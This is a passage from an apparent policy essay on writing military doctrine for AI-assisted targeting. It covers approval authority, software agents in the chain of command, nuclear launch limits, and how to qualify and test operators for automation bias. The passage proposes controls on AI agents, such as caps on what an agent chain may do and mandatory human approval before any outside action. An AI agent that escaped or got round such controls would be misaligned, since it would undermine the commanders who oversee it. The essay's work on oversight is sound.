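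The Joint Staff has since replaced that instruction, and Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon removed the numerical cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. The 2015 text is still a useful model for writing down such a system, but nobody should cite its thresholds as current.

Governments also raise and lower the approval level. During the air war against Islamic State, the head of US Central Command originally had to decide on strikes that might kill civilians. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*, the coalition then let the task force commander or a deputy decide. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) explains the change by noting that fleeting targets escape in the time it takes to ask a higher headquarters. Six defence officials also described a sliding scale in which the number of civilian casualties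 allowed depended on the target's value and location.

The same thing happened in 2025, when Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a directive giving commanders more freedom over air strikes and raids outside conventional battlefields (CBS News, *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*). An official quoted in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) again blamed slow approvals. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) reports that more than a dozen current and former national security staff described the wider change more critically, citing a lower authorisation level for lethal force, broader target categories and inflated threat assessments.

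The argument from speed is fair, but it is based only on the targets that got away and leaves out the wrong targets that a slower process would have caught. An AI rule written for a general with a legal adviser and a full staff may apply a year later to a colonel with neither. Drafters should therefore name both the approver and the support the approver must have.

Self-defence is the biggest exception. Huntley (2022), in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*, draws on ten years as a Navy lawyer advising on strikes. When enemy forces attack US troops, the highest-ranking person on the ground may receive authority to approve a strike that would otherwise need a general's approval, and the strike often needs no formal collateral damage estimate. Strikes in defence of partner forces are more restricted. The president or the defence secretary must first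 grant the authority to the combatant commander, who can pass it to a subordinate commander if the grant allows.

Huntley also mentions that the *New York Times* accused some special operations personnel of labelling strikes as self-defence to get around the targeting process. If the checks on AI outputs apply only to planned attacks, personnel have one more reason to use that label. The rule should therefore also cover self-defence strikes, though these may need a shorter check.

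### Adding AI without a second chain of command

An AI specialist can advise a commander on the same terms as a military lawyer. As Huntley explains, judge advocates question the intelligence and advise on the law, but they have no veto, and the decision remains the commander's. This is better than appointing an "AI officer" who must sign off every AI-assisted strike, because that would give two people the power to approve or reject the same target, and after a mistake each could point to the other's signature.

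The specialist may still need the power to take a faulty model out of service. Doing so is a decision about the system and doesn't interfere with anyone's authority over a target.

The simplest way to bring AI into the existing chain of command is to add a condition to each commander's delegated authority. A duty commander who may normally approve strikes with no expected civilian casualties would lose that power while the identification rests on AI output alone, and regain it once someone produces evidence that does not depend on that output. This condition is harder to write than a rule that moves every such case one level up, but that rule would only give a higher commander the same AI output, and no commander can waive the legal duty to verify the target.

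### The parts of an authority clause

A usable clause has seven parts. The Joint Staff's 2015 rule on removing protected places from the no-strike list is a good example because it contains most of them.

| Part | Question for the drafter | The 2015 no-strike rule |
|---|---|---|
| Named role | Who holds the power? | The combatant commander |
| Permitted act | What may they do? | Change the status of a protected place |
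| Conditions | What must be true first? | The database shows the new military function; staff record the time and reason |
| Excluded acts | What does the power not cover? | Striking the place while it is still on the list |
| Delegation | Who may pass it on, and to whom? | The commander, to a designated representative |
| Expiry | When does it end? | No end date, only recommended periodic reviews |
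| Lapse | What happens if a condition fails? | No general answer |

The rule also has two exceptions. Forces may strike without changing the list if intelligence confirms military use and the need is time-sensitive, or if troops are taking fire from the place. For use with AI, the first exception would need to specify whether a model's output alone is enough to confirm military use.

A condition works best when two people looking at the same facts would agree on whether it is met. New Pentagon guidance on drones, summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Expands U.S. Base Commanders’ Authority to Counter Drone Threats* (2026), gives up some of that clarity for speed. It gives authority to counter drones to a named role, the base commander, but removes the old limit at the fence line and treats unauthorised drone surveillance as an immediate threat. There are good reasons to act before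 a drone crosses the fence, but it is easier to agree on whether a drone has crossed than on whether one two kilometres away is spying on the base or filming something else.

### Rewriting a vague sentence

Many policies include some version of "A human shall exercise appropriate judgment." The example below, which uses invented names and figures, replaces that sentence with an enforceable rule for one kind of attack.

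1. The duty strike commander may approve an attack on a rocket launcher that the targeting system has recommended, inside Area Blue.
2. Before approving, the commander must view the original image and one item of evidence that does not depend on the system's output, consult the legal adviser, and have a collateral damage estimate less than 30 minutes old that predicts no civilian casualties.
3. The commander may not use this authority against any other type of target or anything on the no-strike list, and may not set the system to approve attacks.
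4. Only the task force commander may delegate this authority, in writing, to a named officer with a current qualification. That officer may not delegate it further.
5. Each approval ends after 20 minutes, or sooner if the sensors lose the launcher. The authority itself ends on 1 March unless the task force commander renews it.
6. If a condition stops being true before the weapon's release, the commander must suspend the attack and may resume it only with a new approval. The commander may refuse any recommendation without showing that it is wrong.

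The revised rule replaces "a human" with the duty strike commander, because a sergeant clicking "accept" would have satisfied the original. It also replaces "shall exercise" with "may approve", because the old wording imposed a duty without granting or limiting any power, so nobody could have exceeded their authority under it.

"Appropriate judgment" has become a list of things to see and hear. An investigator can check the log to see whether the commander opened the image and when the analyst finished the estimate, but can't observe judgment itself. Paragraphs 3 and 4 keep the authority from being extended to new targets by habit or passed down the ranks on a busy night. Paragraph 5 sets time limits because information goes out of date. The Joint Staff's instruction calls collateral damage estimates "perishable", and a street that was empty at noon may be full when school ends. Paragraph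 6 provides a procedure for last-minute changes, so nobody has to invent one, and puts the burden of proof on the recommendation.

The new clause has drawbacks. A commander without a second item of evidence must let the launcher go or ask for help, and some launchers will then fire. A lazy commander could also satisfy the clause by opening the image and glancing at it, because written rules can give people the time, evidence and power they need to judge well but can't make them do it.

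### When the software acts first

When a person is only on the loop, the important decision is whether to switch the software on. The clause should state who may switch it on, against what, where and for how long, and who may stop it.

Doctrine should also compare how long the software waits before acting with how long the monitor needs to examine the image. If the software acts eight seconds after a detection and the monitor needs 15 (invented figures), the monitor can't prevent a first mistake. The drafter can lengthen the delay or acknowledge that the officer who switched the system on has approved everything it will do within its limits. Acknowledging this usually leads to narrower limits.

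Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that human authority should move as tempo and risk change, rather than stay fixed at one point. A person would approve each step when the decision commits a force, supervise when speed matters, and at other times shape the goals and thresholds beforehand. This makes sense for a ship that spends most of the month in quiet water and ten minutes under missile attack. The danger is that control loosens automatically just as events become confusing. A doctrine clause can allow this flexibility if it defines the modes of control in advance and names the officer who may switch between them.

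### Software agents in the chain of command

A software agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that plans a series of steps and carries them out with other tools. The US Army is already organising work around such agents. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts. Documents obtained by Biddle (2026) and described in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* show that the military also wants agents to hack adversaries. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes an agent tool for commanders choosing targets, which has raised concerns about governance.

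Vestner thinks doctrine may have to specify whether AI is a tool or an agent. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, wants commanders to treat software agents as subordinates, qualify them on real missions and give them the commander's intent, while humans hold all authority and own all risk. Nichols has run dozens of agents this way at home since 2023, to buy AI hardware before resellers get it. This is some evidence that agents can follow an aim without constant supervision, but the experience doesn't transfer easily to decisions that can kill people, because a bad purchase only costs money.

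Nichols's own figures suggest caution about the word "subordinate". In tests by the evaluation group METR, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander can usually assume that an officer who can plan a river crossing can also read a map, but cannot make that kind of assumption about an agent, so permission has to be given task by task. Nichols also accepts that an agent, unlike a person, does not become answerable by being given a position. It is therefore better for doctrine to treat an agent as equipment, which cannot hold engagement authority or receive delegation.

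Chains of tasks create a further problem, because a rule may allow each step separately and still let agents give the commander a target that no person decided to look for. Suppose an analyst asks an agent why an enemy radar has gone silent. The agent searches intercepts, moves a drone to look, finds a vehicle, drafts a target nomination and asks another agent for strike options.

Two limits deal with most of this. An agent, and any other agent it calls, may do no more than the person who started the task is authorized to do alone. The chain must also stop for a named person's approval before the first step that changes something outside the agent's own workspace, such as moving a sensor, sending an order or altering a network. A cyber unit could relax the second limit for quick, reversible acts on its own network, such as cutting off an infected laptop, but it should keep the limit for entering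 someone else's network.

### A recommendation from an ally's system

The Cove describes an Australian commander who receives a strike recommendation at 02:47 from a partner country's model, with a confidence of 0.94. The partner's intelligence staff have watched the target for 16 hours. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for the legal adviser, and asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?"

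Legally, Australian commanders answer to Australian law and rules of engagement, whatever the tool's builders assumed. The Cove argues that in practice they work to whichever standard the partner has built into the tool. Before deployment, someone has to settle which standard applies, because commanders cannot compare two countries' rules in 90 seconds.

The 0.94 doesn't help the commander much. It might be the model's score for "this is a launcher of type X", measured on images from another region. It gives no information about nearby civilians or whether anyone in the partner's headquarters checked the match.

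A clause for coalition use could treat a partner's AI recommendation as information and require the approver to have authority for the attack from their own country. The partner would have to send the recommendation's provenance (the record of which data, model version and organisation produced it) and state what its staff had verified. If any of that were missing, the approver would treat the target as unverified. The Cove suggests flagging partner-provided recommendations, which would change the paperwork and the later review but would not stop the strike. A flag would help investigators but do little to protect people near the target. The journal also proposes requiring a second authority for these strikes, which would offer more protection.

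Experience with human partners supports some caution. Huntley notes that strikes in defence of unaccompanied partner forces, particularly in Syria, posed an especially high risk to civilians, and that often no US troops were present to vet the information. But an ally whose work is rechecked every time may share it more slowly. Two countries can reduce the need for rechecking by inspecting each other's procedures in peacetime and agreeing which of the other's checks each will accept as its own.

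### When communications fail

"Communications failure" covers several situations, and a clause should distinguish between them. A commander may lose contact with headquarters, an operator may lose contact with the software, or the software may lose the data it depends on.

Commanders who lose contact with headquarters should keep the right of self-defence and, until it expires, the authority they already hold, but losing contact should not give them any new authority. If headquarters wants them to have wider powers in that event, it can grant those powers in writing beforehand. Software that has lost contact with its operator should normally start no new actions. Nichols would go further and build trust in agents by watching how they perform when cut off. An exercise is a good place to do that, since an enemy should not be able to widen a machine's freedom to attack by jamming a radio link.

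A rule that everything stops when the link fails lets the enemy shut the system down by cutting the link. For a ship's missile defences, stopping could be the most dangerous choice. The captain's activation order should state whether the system continues without a link, and until when. Lost data is harder to manage because the screen may keep showing an old picture. The screen should show when each target was last observed, and the authority to attack it should lapse once that observation is too old.

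### Choices settled before anyone signs

Imagine that a system finds 200 possible targets and shows a commander the best ten, ranked mainly by how quickly aircraft can reach them. The commander approves six, but whoever set the ranking had already ruled out 190. Annett writes that power increasingly comes from structuring choices by filtering information and ranking options. Peter Layton, a researcher whom The Cove cites, says that AI favours what people can count over what they can't, and easier targets over harder ones.

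Showing the commander all 200 would not solve the problem. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) cites research in which more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. Matei and Reed want AI to send each level of command only what it needs. In their opening scene, a Ukrainian intelligence officer sees one alert about an armoured column and requests a strike without looking at the full sensor feeds. The speed is attractive, but this approach depends on the alert being right.

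The drafter can treat the choice of ranking criteria as a decision for which named roles are responsible. The commander approves the criteria, the targeting officer maintains them, and a contractor may not change them without the targeting officer's consent. The screen should show how many items the filter removed and on what grounds, and any member of the staff should be able to open the discarded list. Someone also has to check a sample of the list from time to time, because access makes no difference if nobody uses it.

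### Nuclear launch as an absolute boundary

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The boundary is that no software may make that decision, or carry out a launch without a human order. Unlike almost every clause above, this one should have no conditions, exceptions or expiry date.

Congress has moved slowly towards writing human control of nuclear launches into law. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have denied federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous AI system without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. The defence act for fiscal 2025 declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. This policy statement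 is weaker than the prohibition that the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed in 2026.

Diplomats made more progress, according to *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026). The United States pledged in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep decisions on nuclear use under human control. France, Britain and the United States promised to "maintain human control" in a paper for that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September 2024, 61 states supported a non-binding blueprint with a similar commitment, and two months later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions on nuclear use. These pledges carry little legal force, but Erskine and Miller find very little support anywhere for full automation.

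It makes sense to ban automated nuclear retaliation without exception, even though flexible limits are better for most other decisions. An enemy may be less likely to attack if it knows that a machine will strike back even after the leaders are dead. But the same machine could start a nuclear war over a false alarm, with nobody able to stop it, and no later correction could repair that mistake.

The current dispute is about AI in warning and planning. In its 2024 guidance, the US promises human involvement in every step that is critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Because it includes "informing", the pledge covers the work that leads up to a decision, but it doesn't exclude AI from that work. Supporters can argue that faster analysis of sensor data would give a president more time to think. Erskine and Miller accept that AI may have some stabilising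 effects, but they worry that a president who can't understand or audit the analysis may merely endorse it. The 18 organisations in the US intelligence community could also send competing assessments from different AI systems during a crisis.

Attack warning therefore needs its own conditional clause, separate from the absolute clause on launch. It might require human analysts to examine the original sensor data, and it might forbid anyone to pass an attack warning to the president without stating how much the warning relies on AI output. If one sentence about "human control" covers both subjects, a government can keep its promise on launch while leaving the warning system unregulated.

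### Mission command and the case for fewer rules

Many officers will object that this much detail conflicts with mission command, the practice of giving subordinates an aim and leaving them to choose the method. US Army doctrine, which Matei and Reed quote, describes it as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". Its supporters argue that plans fail on contact with an enemy and that the person on the spot knows the situation best. A captain who has to search a 45-cell matrix under fire will decide too late or ignore the matrix. Detailed rules also give headquarters more reasons to interfere, and Matei and Reed warn that senior commanders are already tempted to micromanage because of the view of the battlefield AI gives them.

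Armed forces know how to keep rules short. A writer for Just Security recalls that the rules of engagement for the 2003 invasion of Iraq fitted on a pocket card, but adds that the rules aren't really that simple. The card works because lawyers and staff have dealt with the complications elsewhere.

But mission command depends on competent people, mutual trust and shared understanding, and AI disturbs these conditions. A captain and a colonel who trained together may meet them, but neither shares an understanding with a model that a contractor has just updated. Matei and Reed also cite a warning by two other scholars that people who trust a reliable system too much may end up, in effect, taking orders from it. Leaving the method to the subordinate is then no protection, because the software is choosing the method.

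Having fewer rules does not always make decisions faster. The commander in The Cove's example spent part of the 90 seconds making up a procedure. Agreeing on an answer a month earlier would have saved time.

A reasonable compromise is to fix a small number of limits and leave the rest to the people doing the work. Commanders would have to follow the rules on who approves an attack, what evidence they need and what the software may start. They could decide for themselves how to search an area, organise the shift or use AI for planning. The full clauses belong in an annex that the staff study before deployment. The card for the night shift might have four lines:

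- Use the system freely to search, track and look again.
- Only the duty strike commander approves an attack.
- If all the evidence comes from the system, do not approve. Get other evidence or call the task force commander.
- If the link fails, start no new attacks. You may always defend yourself and your unit.

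## Setting qualification requirements for each role

A rule that only a qualified officer may approve a strike does little until somebody writes down what the officer must have shown. Attendance at a course isn't enough, and neither is rank or a login to the software. For work with an AI decision support system, a qualification needs six parts:

- The holder knows the system's limits: which objects, places and weather the model handles badly, and what it doesn't look for at all.
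- The holder has found the system's errors in a test that mixed them with correct outputs, without knowing how many there were.
- The holder can do the task without the system. An analyst who can't recognise a launcher in a raw image has no way of noticing that the yellow box is around a lorry.
- The holder may refuse an output or ask for more time.
- The qualification expires on a stated date.
- The document lists the grounds for withdrawal and names the person who may withdraw it.

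Authority to refuse belongs with the skills because a sergeant who spots a false detection and expects a reprimand for slowing the shift may well accept it anyway. An examiner can test whether a candidate will refuse by having someone play an impatient senior officer who, halfway through the exam, presses the candidate to clear an item that is wrong. The job requires the candidate both to spot the mistake and to refuse to clear it.

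### Certificates that already exist

US forces already certify people for one narrow part of targeting, estimating collateral damage. The Joint Staff's method is meant for analysts who have trained in it and hold a certificate. The certificate is a good model because it covers a single task with a set method. An examiner can give every candidate the same building, weapon and time of day, and compare their estimates with the one the method yields. There is no set method for judging whether a detection is correct, so the examiner needs images for which the correct answer is already known.

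Other standards apply to the product instead of the person. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) cover target development and the intelligence behind it. In principle, a target folder could meet such a standard even if the officer who compiled it had copied every entry from a model. Job descriptions are a little more useful for setting requirements. The DoD Cyber Exchange, a Pentagon website on its cyber workforce, describes a joint targeting analyst who develops targets at every level from a whole system down to a single entity, and builds and maintains electronic target folders. A drafter can turn a duty like that into a test by giving the candidate a folder with one wrong AI-generated entry and checking whether the candidate catches it.

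Air defence units certify crews as well as individuals. A targeting cell should consider doing the same, because some errors come from how people work together, even when each person is competent at their own job.

### Who sets the standard, and what current courses test

In the United States, the Joint Chiefs of Staff issue common standards for targeting, and the services and combatant commands train people to meet them. A unit that wants other headquarters to recognise its certificate in AI-assisted targeting should consult training specialists, who are likely to know what a targeting officer must be able to do, and automation specialists, who are likely to be the first to hear that a ranking tool has changed. It should then take the draft to the Military Targeting Committee, a forum where the targeting community deals with shared problems. It can do this through a targeting analyst, since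 the DoD Cyber Exchange lists giving input to the committee's meetings among the tasks an analyst may have.

Most current AI education trains technical staff or teaches general AI literacy. In early 2026 the US Army opened a career field for AI officers, known as 49B, with graduate-level training in building, deploying and maintaining AI systems, which is suitable preparation for technical staff. At West Point, every cadet learns the basics of working with AI, whatever their degree subject. The curriculum that NSPM-11 ordered also focuses on literacy. This background is useful in a targeting cell, but it doesn't show whether a particular lieutenant can catch the mistakes of the system they will use.

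### Patriot and Aegis

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis are air defence systems that can identify an incoming aircraft or missile and fire at it without human action. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare them because their automation is very similar but the two services use it differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and critics said the training consisted of "rote drills" when crews needed practice in judgement. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work to identify a radar track, and they can do so manually even while the system runs automatically.

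During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Kahn and colleagues also count a third friendly-fire incident, in which a Patriot battery was misidentified as an enemy missile site. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how the shootdowns happened. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and led the Army's internal study of crew vigilance after the war.

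The F-18 case is more useful for designing a test. After the loss of the Tornado, units put their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for its target and hit the F-18, which happened to be in the area.

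According to Hawley, the tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. A written question about modes would catch someone who did not know, but not someone who would forget under pressure. To catch both, an examiner has to put a whole crew under pressure and wait for someone to give an order whose meaning depends on the mode.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had put less experienced people in the crews and given them less training. Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper against relying on the automatic mode, and a member of the investigating team later said the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

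A unit can withdraw an analyst's certificate if the analyst ignores the training. But if an analyst follows the training and still accepts a false target, everyone who took the same course is likely to make the same mistake, so the unit needs to change the course and retest them all.

The Army improved Patriot training after 2003. Crews now practise incidents like the two shootdowns and learn how to question the system's identifications. But by 2017 the courses were not much longer, and Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" could mean for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon. People are bad at watching a usually correct screen for long periods, even if they are certified.

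Distrusting the machine can also lead to deaths. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending.

The comparison of the two systems is suggestive, but it can't show which service trains its people better. There are only a few incidents, the systems have different missions, and nobody has compared the number of mistakes with the number of correct decisions. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote as evidence of healthy scepticism dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident, so it doesn't show what that crew had learned. It warns sailors that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be faulty. But it also tells them that "we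 must assume that the contact is an enemy" if there is no correct reply and time is short, so a sailor could pass a test on the manual and still shoot down an airliner.

An AI qualification exam should include wrong outputs that look right and correct outputs the candidate has some reason to doubt. It should also include cases where the system produces no output, to see what the candidate assumes.

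### Does experience with AI help?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, could tell their own side's aircraft from an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most of their first answers, they saw a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

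People with the least AI background (knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it, combined) changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it.

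If that is right, a one-hour introduction to AI could leave a unit worse off than no course at all. But the evidence is weaker than the curve suggests. The rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on the AI, not mistakes. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly, so the top of the scale had few real experts. The experiment also compared different people rather than following anyone through a course.

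Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 future army officers at West Point in May 2025. They compared these cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. On the easier aircraft, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

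This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training caused the difference. The cadets chose to take part, and they weren't randomly assigned to attend West Point. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets also identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, which is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores deals with part of this problem, but perhaps not all of it.

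In the combined sample of cadets, neither AI background nor practice scores significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. A quiz about AI may therefore be a poor way to qualify staff, and being good at the task may not be enough to protect them. The remaining option is to test candidates directly, by showing them wrong outputs and counting how many they accept.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when they read that the AI or human analyst had extensive testing and training (8.5 percent of trials) than when they read that it was still in testing (4.6 percent). The public made almost no distinction between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It could also be a weakness, because the advisers described as well tested were wrong just as often as the others in the experiment. An officer who trusts a system because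 of its description needs some assurance that the description is accurate.

Distrust is harder to judge from these results. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice at about the same rate, in 44 to 45 percent of trials. But the advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so for that figure to be right, participants would have had to reject nearly nine-tenths of the correct advice. The count probably includes people who kept an answer the AI agreed with.

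Avoiding errors is also harder in a targeting cell than it was in the experiment. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a Maven analyst may see the yellow box first. Analysts may also miss what the machine leaves out, and the experiment could not measure how often people do this. Other research with military participants is mostly about attitudes. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Lushenko and Sparrow that found military participants fairly trusting of AI in theory but conservative about how to use and oversee it. Such surveys are useful for planning a course, but an examiner can't use them to determine who will catch an error.

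### Can training remove automation bias?

Training and experience probably do not prevent automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments available at the time and found the bias in both beginners and experts, working alone or in teams. It concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. Complacency, meaning too little checking of the machine, occurred when several tasks competed for people's attention, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

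Experts in a product can also rely on it too much. Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's driver-assistance system in 2016. Kahn and colleagues quote an email he wrote afterwards: "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits".

Some kinds of training do help. In a laboratory experiment, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Experiencing the aid's rare failures during training made participants check its advice more thoroughly, although it did not necessarily stop them from following false advice. The experiment was small and did not involve targeting, but it fits with what the Army did after 2003 and is a reason to let trainees experience the system being wrong instead of telling them that it might be.

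Dropping a verification step because everyone on the shift is qualified would be a mistake. Qualification makes a person more likely to do the check well, and it screens out some people who can't do it.

### Requirements by role

The table applies the six parts to each role. The validity periods are examples, and a unit should shorten them when its software changes often. Everyone must requalify on the relevant parts after a major model update.

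| Role | Limits to know | Errors to find in the test | Task to do without AI | What the holder may refuse | Valid for, and grounds for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Objects, terrain and weather the model handles badly; how summaries lose doubts in the original | False detections, unmarked objects, claims with no source | Search raw images; write an assessment from the original reports | To accept a detection or put their name to a draft | 6 months; accepts outputs without opening the evidence |
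| System operator | What each filter hides; what each mode allows the software to start | Old map data, a wrong filter, an order given in the wrong mode | Maintain the map and target list by hand | To run a step whose effect they can't predict | 6 months; uses functions the qualification doesn't cover |
| Targeting officer | What the ranking measures and leaves out | Two "sources" that are really one; a protected site on the list | Build a short priority list from the commander's guidance | To nominate a target | 12 months; repeatedly nominates targets without separate evidence |
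| Legal adviser | What a confidence score means; what the system's legal reviewers assumed | An outdated damage estimate; a score presented as proof of identity | Advise from the original evidence | To treat an incomplete file as ready for advice | 12 months; gives advice without seeing the required evidence |
| Commander | How staff and software chose the options on the screen | A strong-looking option with a weak identification; a missing alternative | Decide from a spoken briefing with the screens off | To approve any recommendation | 12 months or one deployment; approves without the required evidence |
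| Technical staff | How a change in data or model affects each group of users | A broken feed, the wrong model version, wrong access rights | Restore the last working version or help staff move to a manual process | To release an update that failed its tests | 12 months; changes the system without telling its users |

Legal advisers need to know what a confidence score leaves out. Commanders need to be able to tell a well-supported identification from a weak one, because they are the last people who can stop a strike. Neither role requires knowing how to train a neural network. Commanders may resist sitting an exam, especially if a captain marks it, but they might more readily accept a private exercise with an experienced examiner from another headquarters.

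Someone who fills two roles should meet the requirements for both, as when an analyst in a small cell also runs the software. The examiner should not work for the company that sells the system, because a vendor has an interest in finding that users cope well with its product.

Withdrawal of a qualification should take effect immediately, but it doesn't have to be a punishment. An analyst who misses too many errors can return to supervised work, retrain and retake the test. If withdrawal ends careers, analysts will hide their mistakes and their friends will help them. Deliberate misconduct, such as recording checks that never took place, should be handled through the disciplinary system.

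### Working out a pass mark

A seeded error is a known mistake that an examiner places among AI outputs to see whether reviewers find it. Suppose a unit wants analysts who miss fewer than 5 percent of AI errors. How many seeded errors must candidates find to show they meet that standard?

Start with a candidate who is just not good enough, and misses exactly 5 percent. This person has a 0.95 chance of catching any one error. If the errors are independent, the chance of catching *n* errors in a row is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times, or 0.95ⁿ. The unit wants the chance of passing such a candidate to be no more than 5 percent:

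0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The test needs at least 59 errors. With 58, the borderline candidate would have a 5.1 percent chance of a perfect score, and with 59 the chance falls to 4.8 percent. For other standards, the number of errors *n* must satisfy *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*), where *C* is the confidence required and *p* is the miss rate that the unit wants to rule out. A unit that only has to rule out a miss rate of 10 percent needs 29 errors and no misses.

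Allowing one miss makes the test longer. The borderline candidate can now pass either by catching everything or by missing exactly one of the *n* errors, so the two chances have to be added:

0.95ⁿ + *n* × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

This requires 93 errors. The longer test is fairer to good candidates, as the figures below show.

| Test | Miss rate that a pass rules out, with 95% confidence | Chance of passing for someone who misses 1% of errors | Chance of passing for someone who misses 20% |
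|---|---|---|---|
| 59 errors, no misses | 5% or more | 55% | Almost none |
| 93 errors, one miss allowed | 5% or more | 76% | Almost none |
| 20 errors, no misses | 14% or more | 82% | 1% |
| 20 errors, four misses allowed | About 40% or more | Almost 100% | 63% |

A typical course might end with 20 questions and a pass mark of 80 percent. Even if every question were a realistic seeded error, a candidate could get 16 right and still miss nearly two-fifths of AI errors at work. A perfect score only rules out miss rates of about 14 percent and above. If the questions ask for definitions of machine learning, the score doesn't measure the miss rate at all. A short quiz is still a sensible way to check that someone knows the local rules, such as whom to call at night.

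"95 percent confidence" means that a candidate who misses 5 percent or more of errors would pass the test no more than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that a particular person who passed has a 95 percent chance of being good enough, which also depends on how many weak candidates took the test. Someone who misses exactly 5 percent of errors has a 22 percent chance of passing the 59-error test at least once in five attempts, so a unit should limit retakes, require training between them and use new errors each time.

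The calculation is valid only if the errors are independent and typical of the work. Fifty-nine pictures of the same well-drilling lorry test little more than one picture would. The examiner should collect real errors of different kinds, from different places and in different weather, and draw from them at random. Some should be omissions, such as a launcher that the model did not mark. If omissions are the main danger, the test should include 59 of them, counted separately, because a candidate could be excellent at rejecting false boxes but still miss objects elsewhere in the image.

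The test also has to include correct outputs, or a candidate could pass by rejecting everything. For example, an examiner could mix 59 errors with 241 correct outputs and fail anyone who rejects more than 24 of the correct ones. The 300 items would take five hours at a minute each.

That test would still be easier than the job, because one item in five is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more automation bias errors when the machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An analyst who expects errors in an exam will also look for them. At a more realistic rate of one error in 20, the candidate would need to review 1,180 items, which would take almost 20 hours. A unit can spread these over several training shifts and later supplement them with seeded errors during live work.

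The method suits analysts, who make hundreds of similar decisions, but not a commander who approves three strikes a week, each different. For commanders and legal advisers, a handful of long scenarios will show more about how they reason, although nobody should report the result as a percentage.

### Certificates and false assurance

A unit whose operators are qualified may stop worrying about its system. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes the best case against putting too much weight on qualification. It treats brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to an adversary as design problems, "not operator problems", and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. ARI therefore wants the system itself certified before the government signs the contract.

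This is right about a large class of errors. If the screen shows a label and a score but not the original image, even the best analyst can't find the mistake. Training the analyst may make things worse, because the approving officer can then rely on the analyst's judgment and later blame the analyst for the error.

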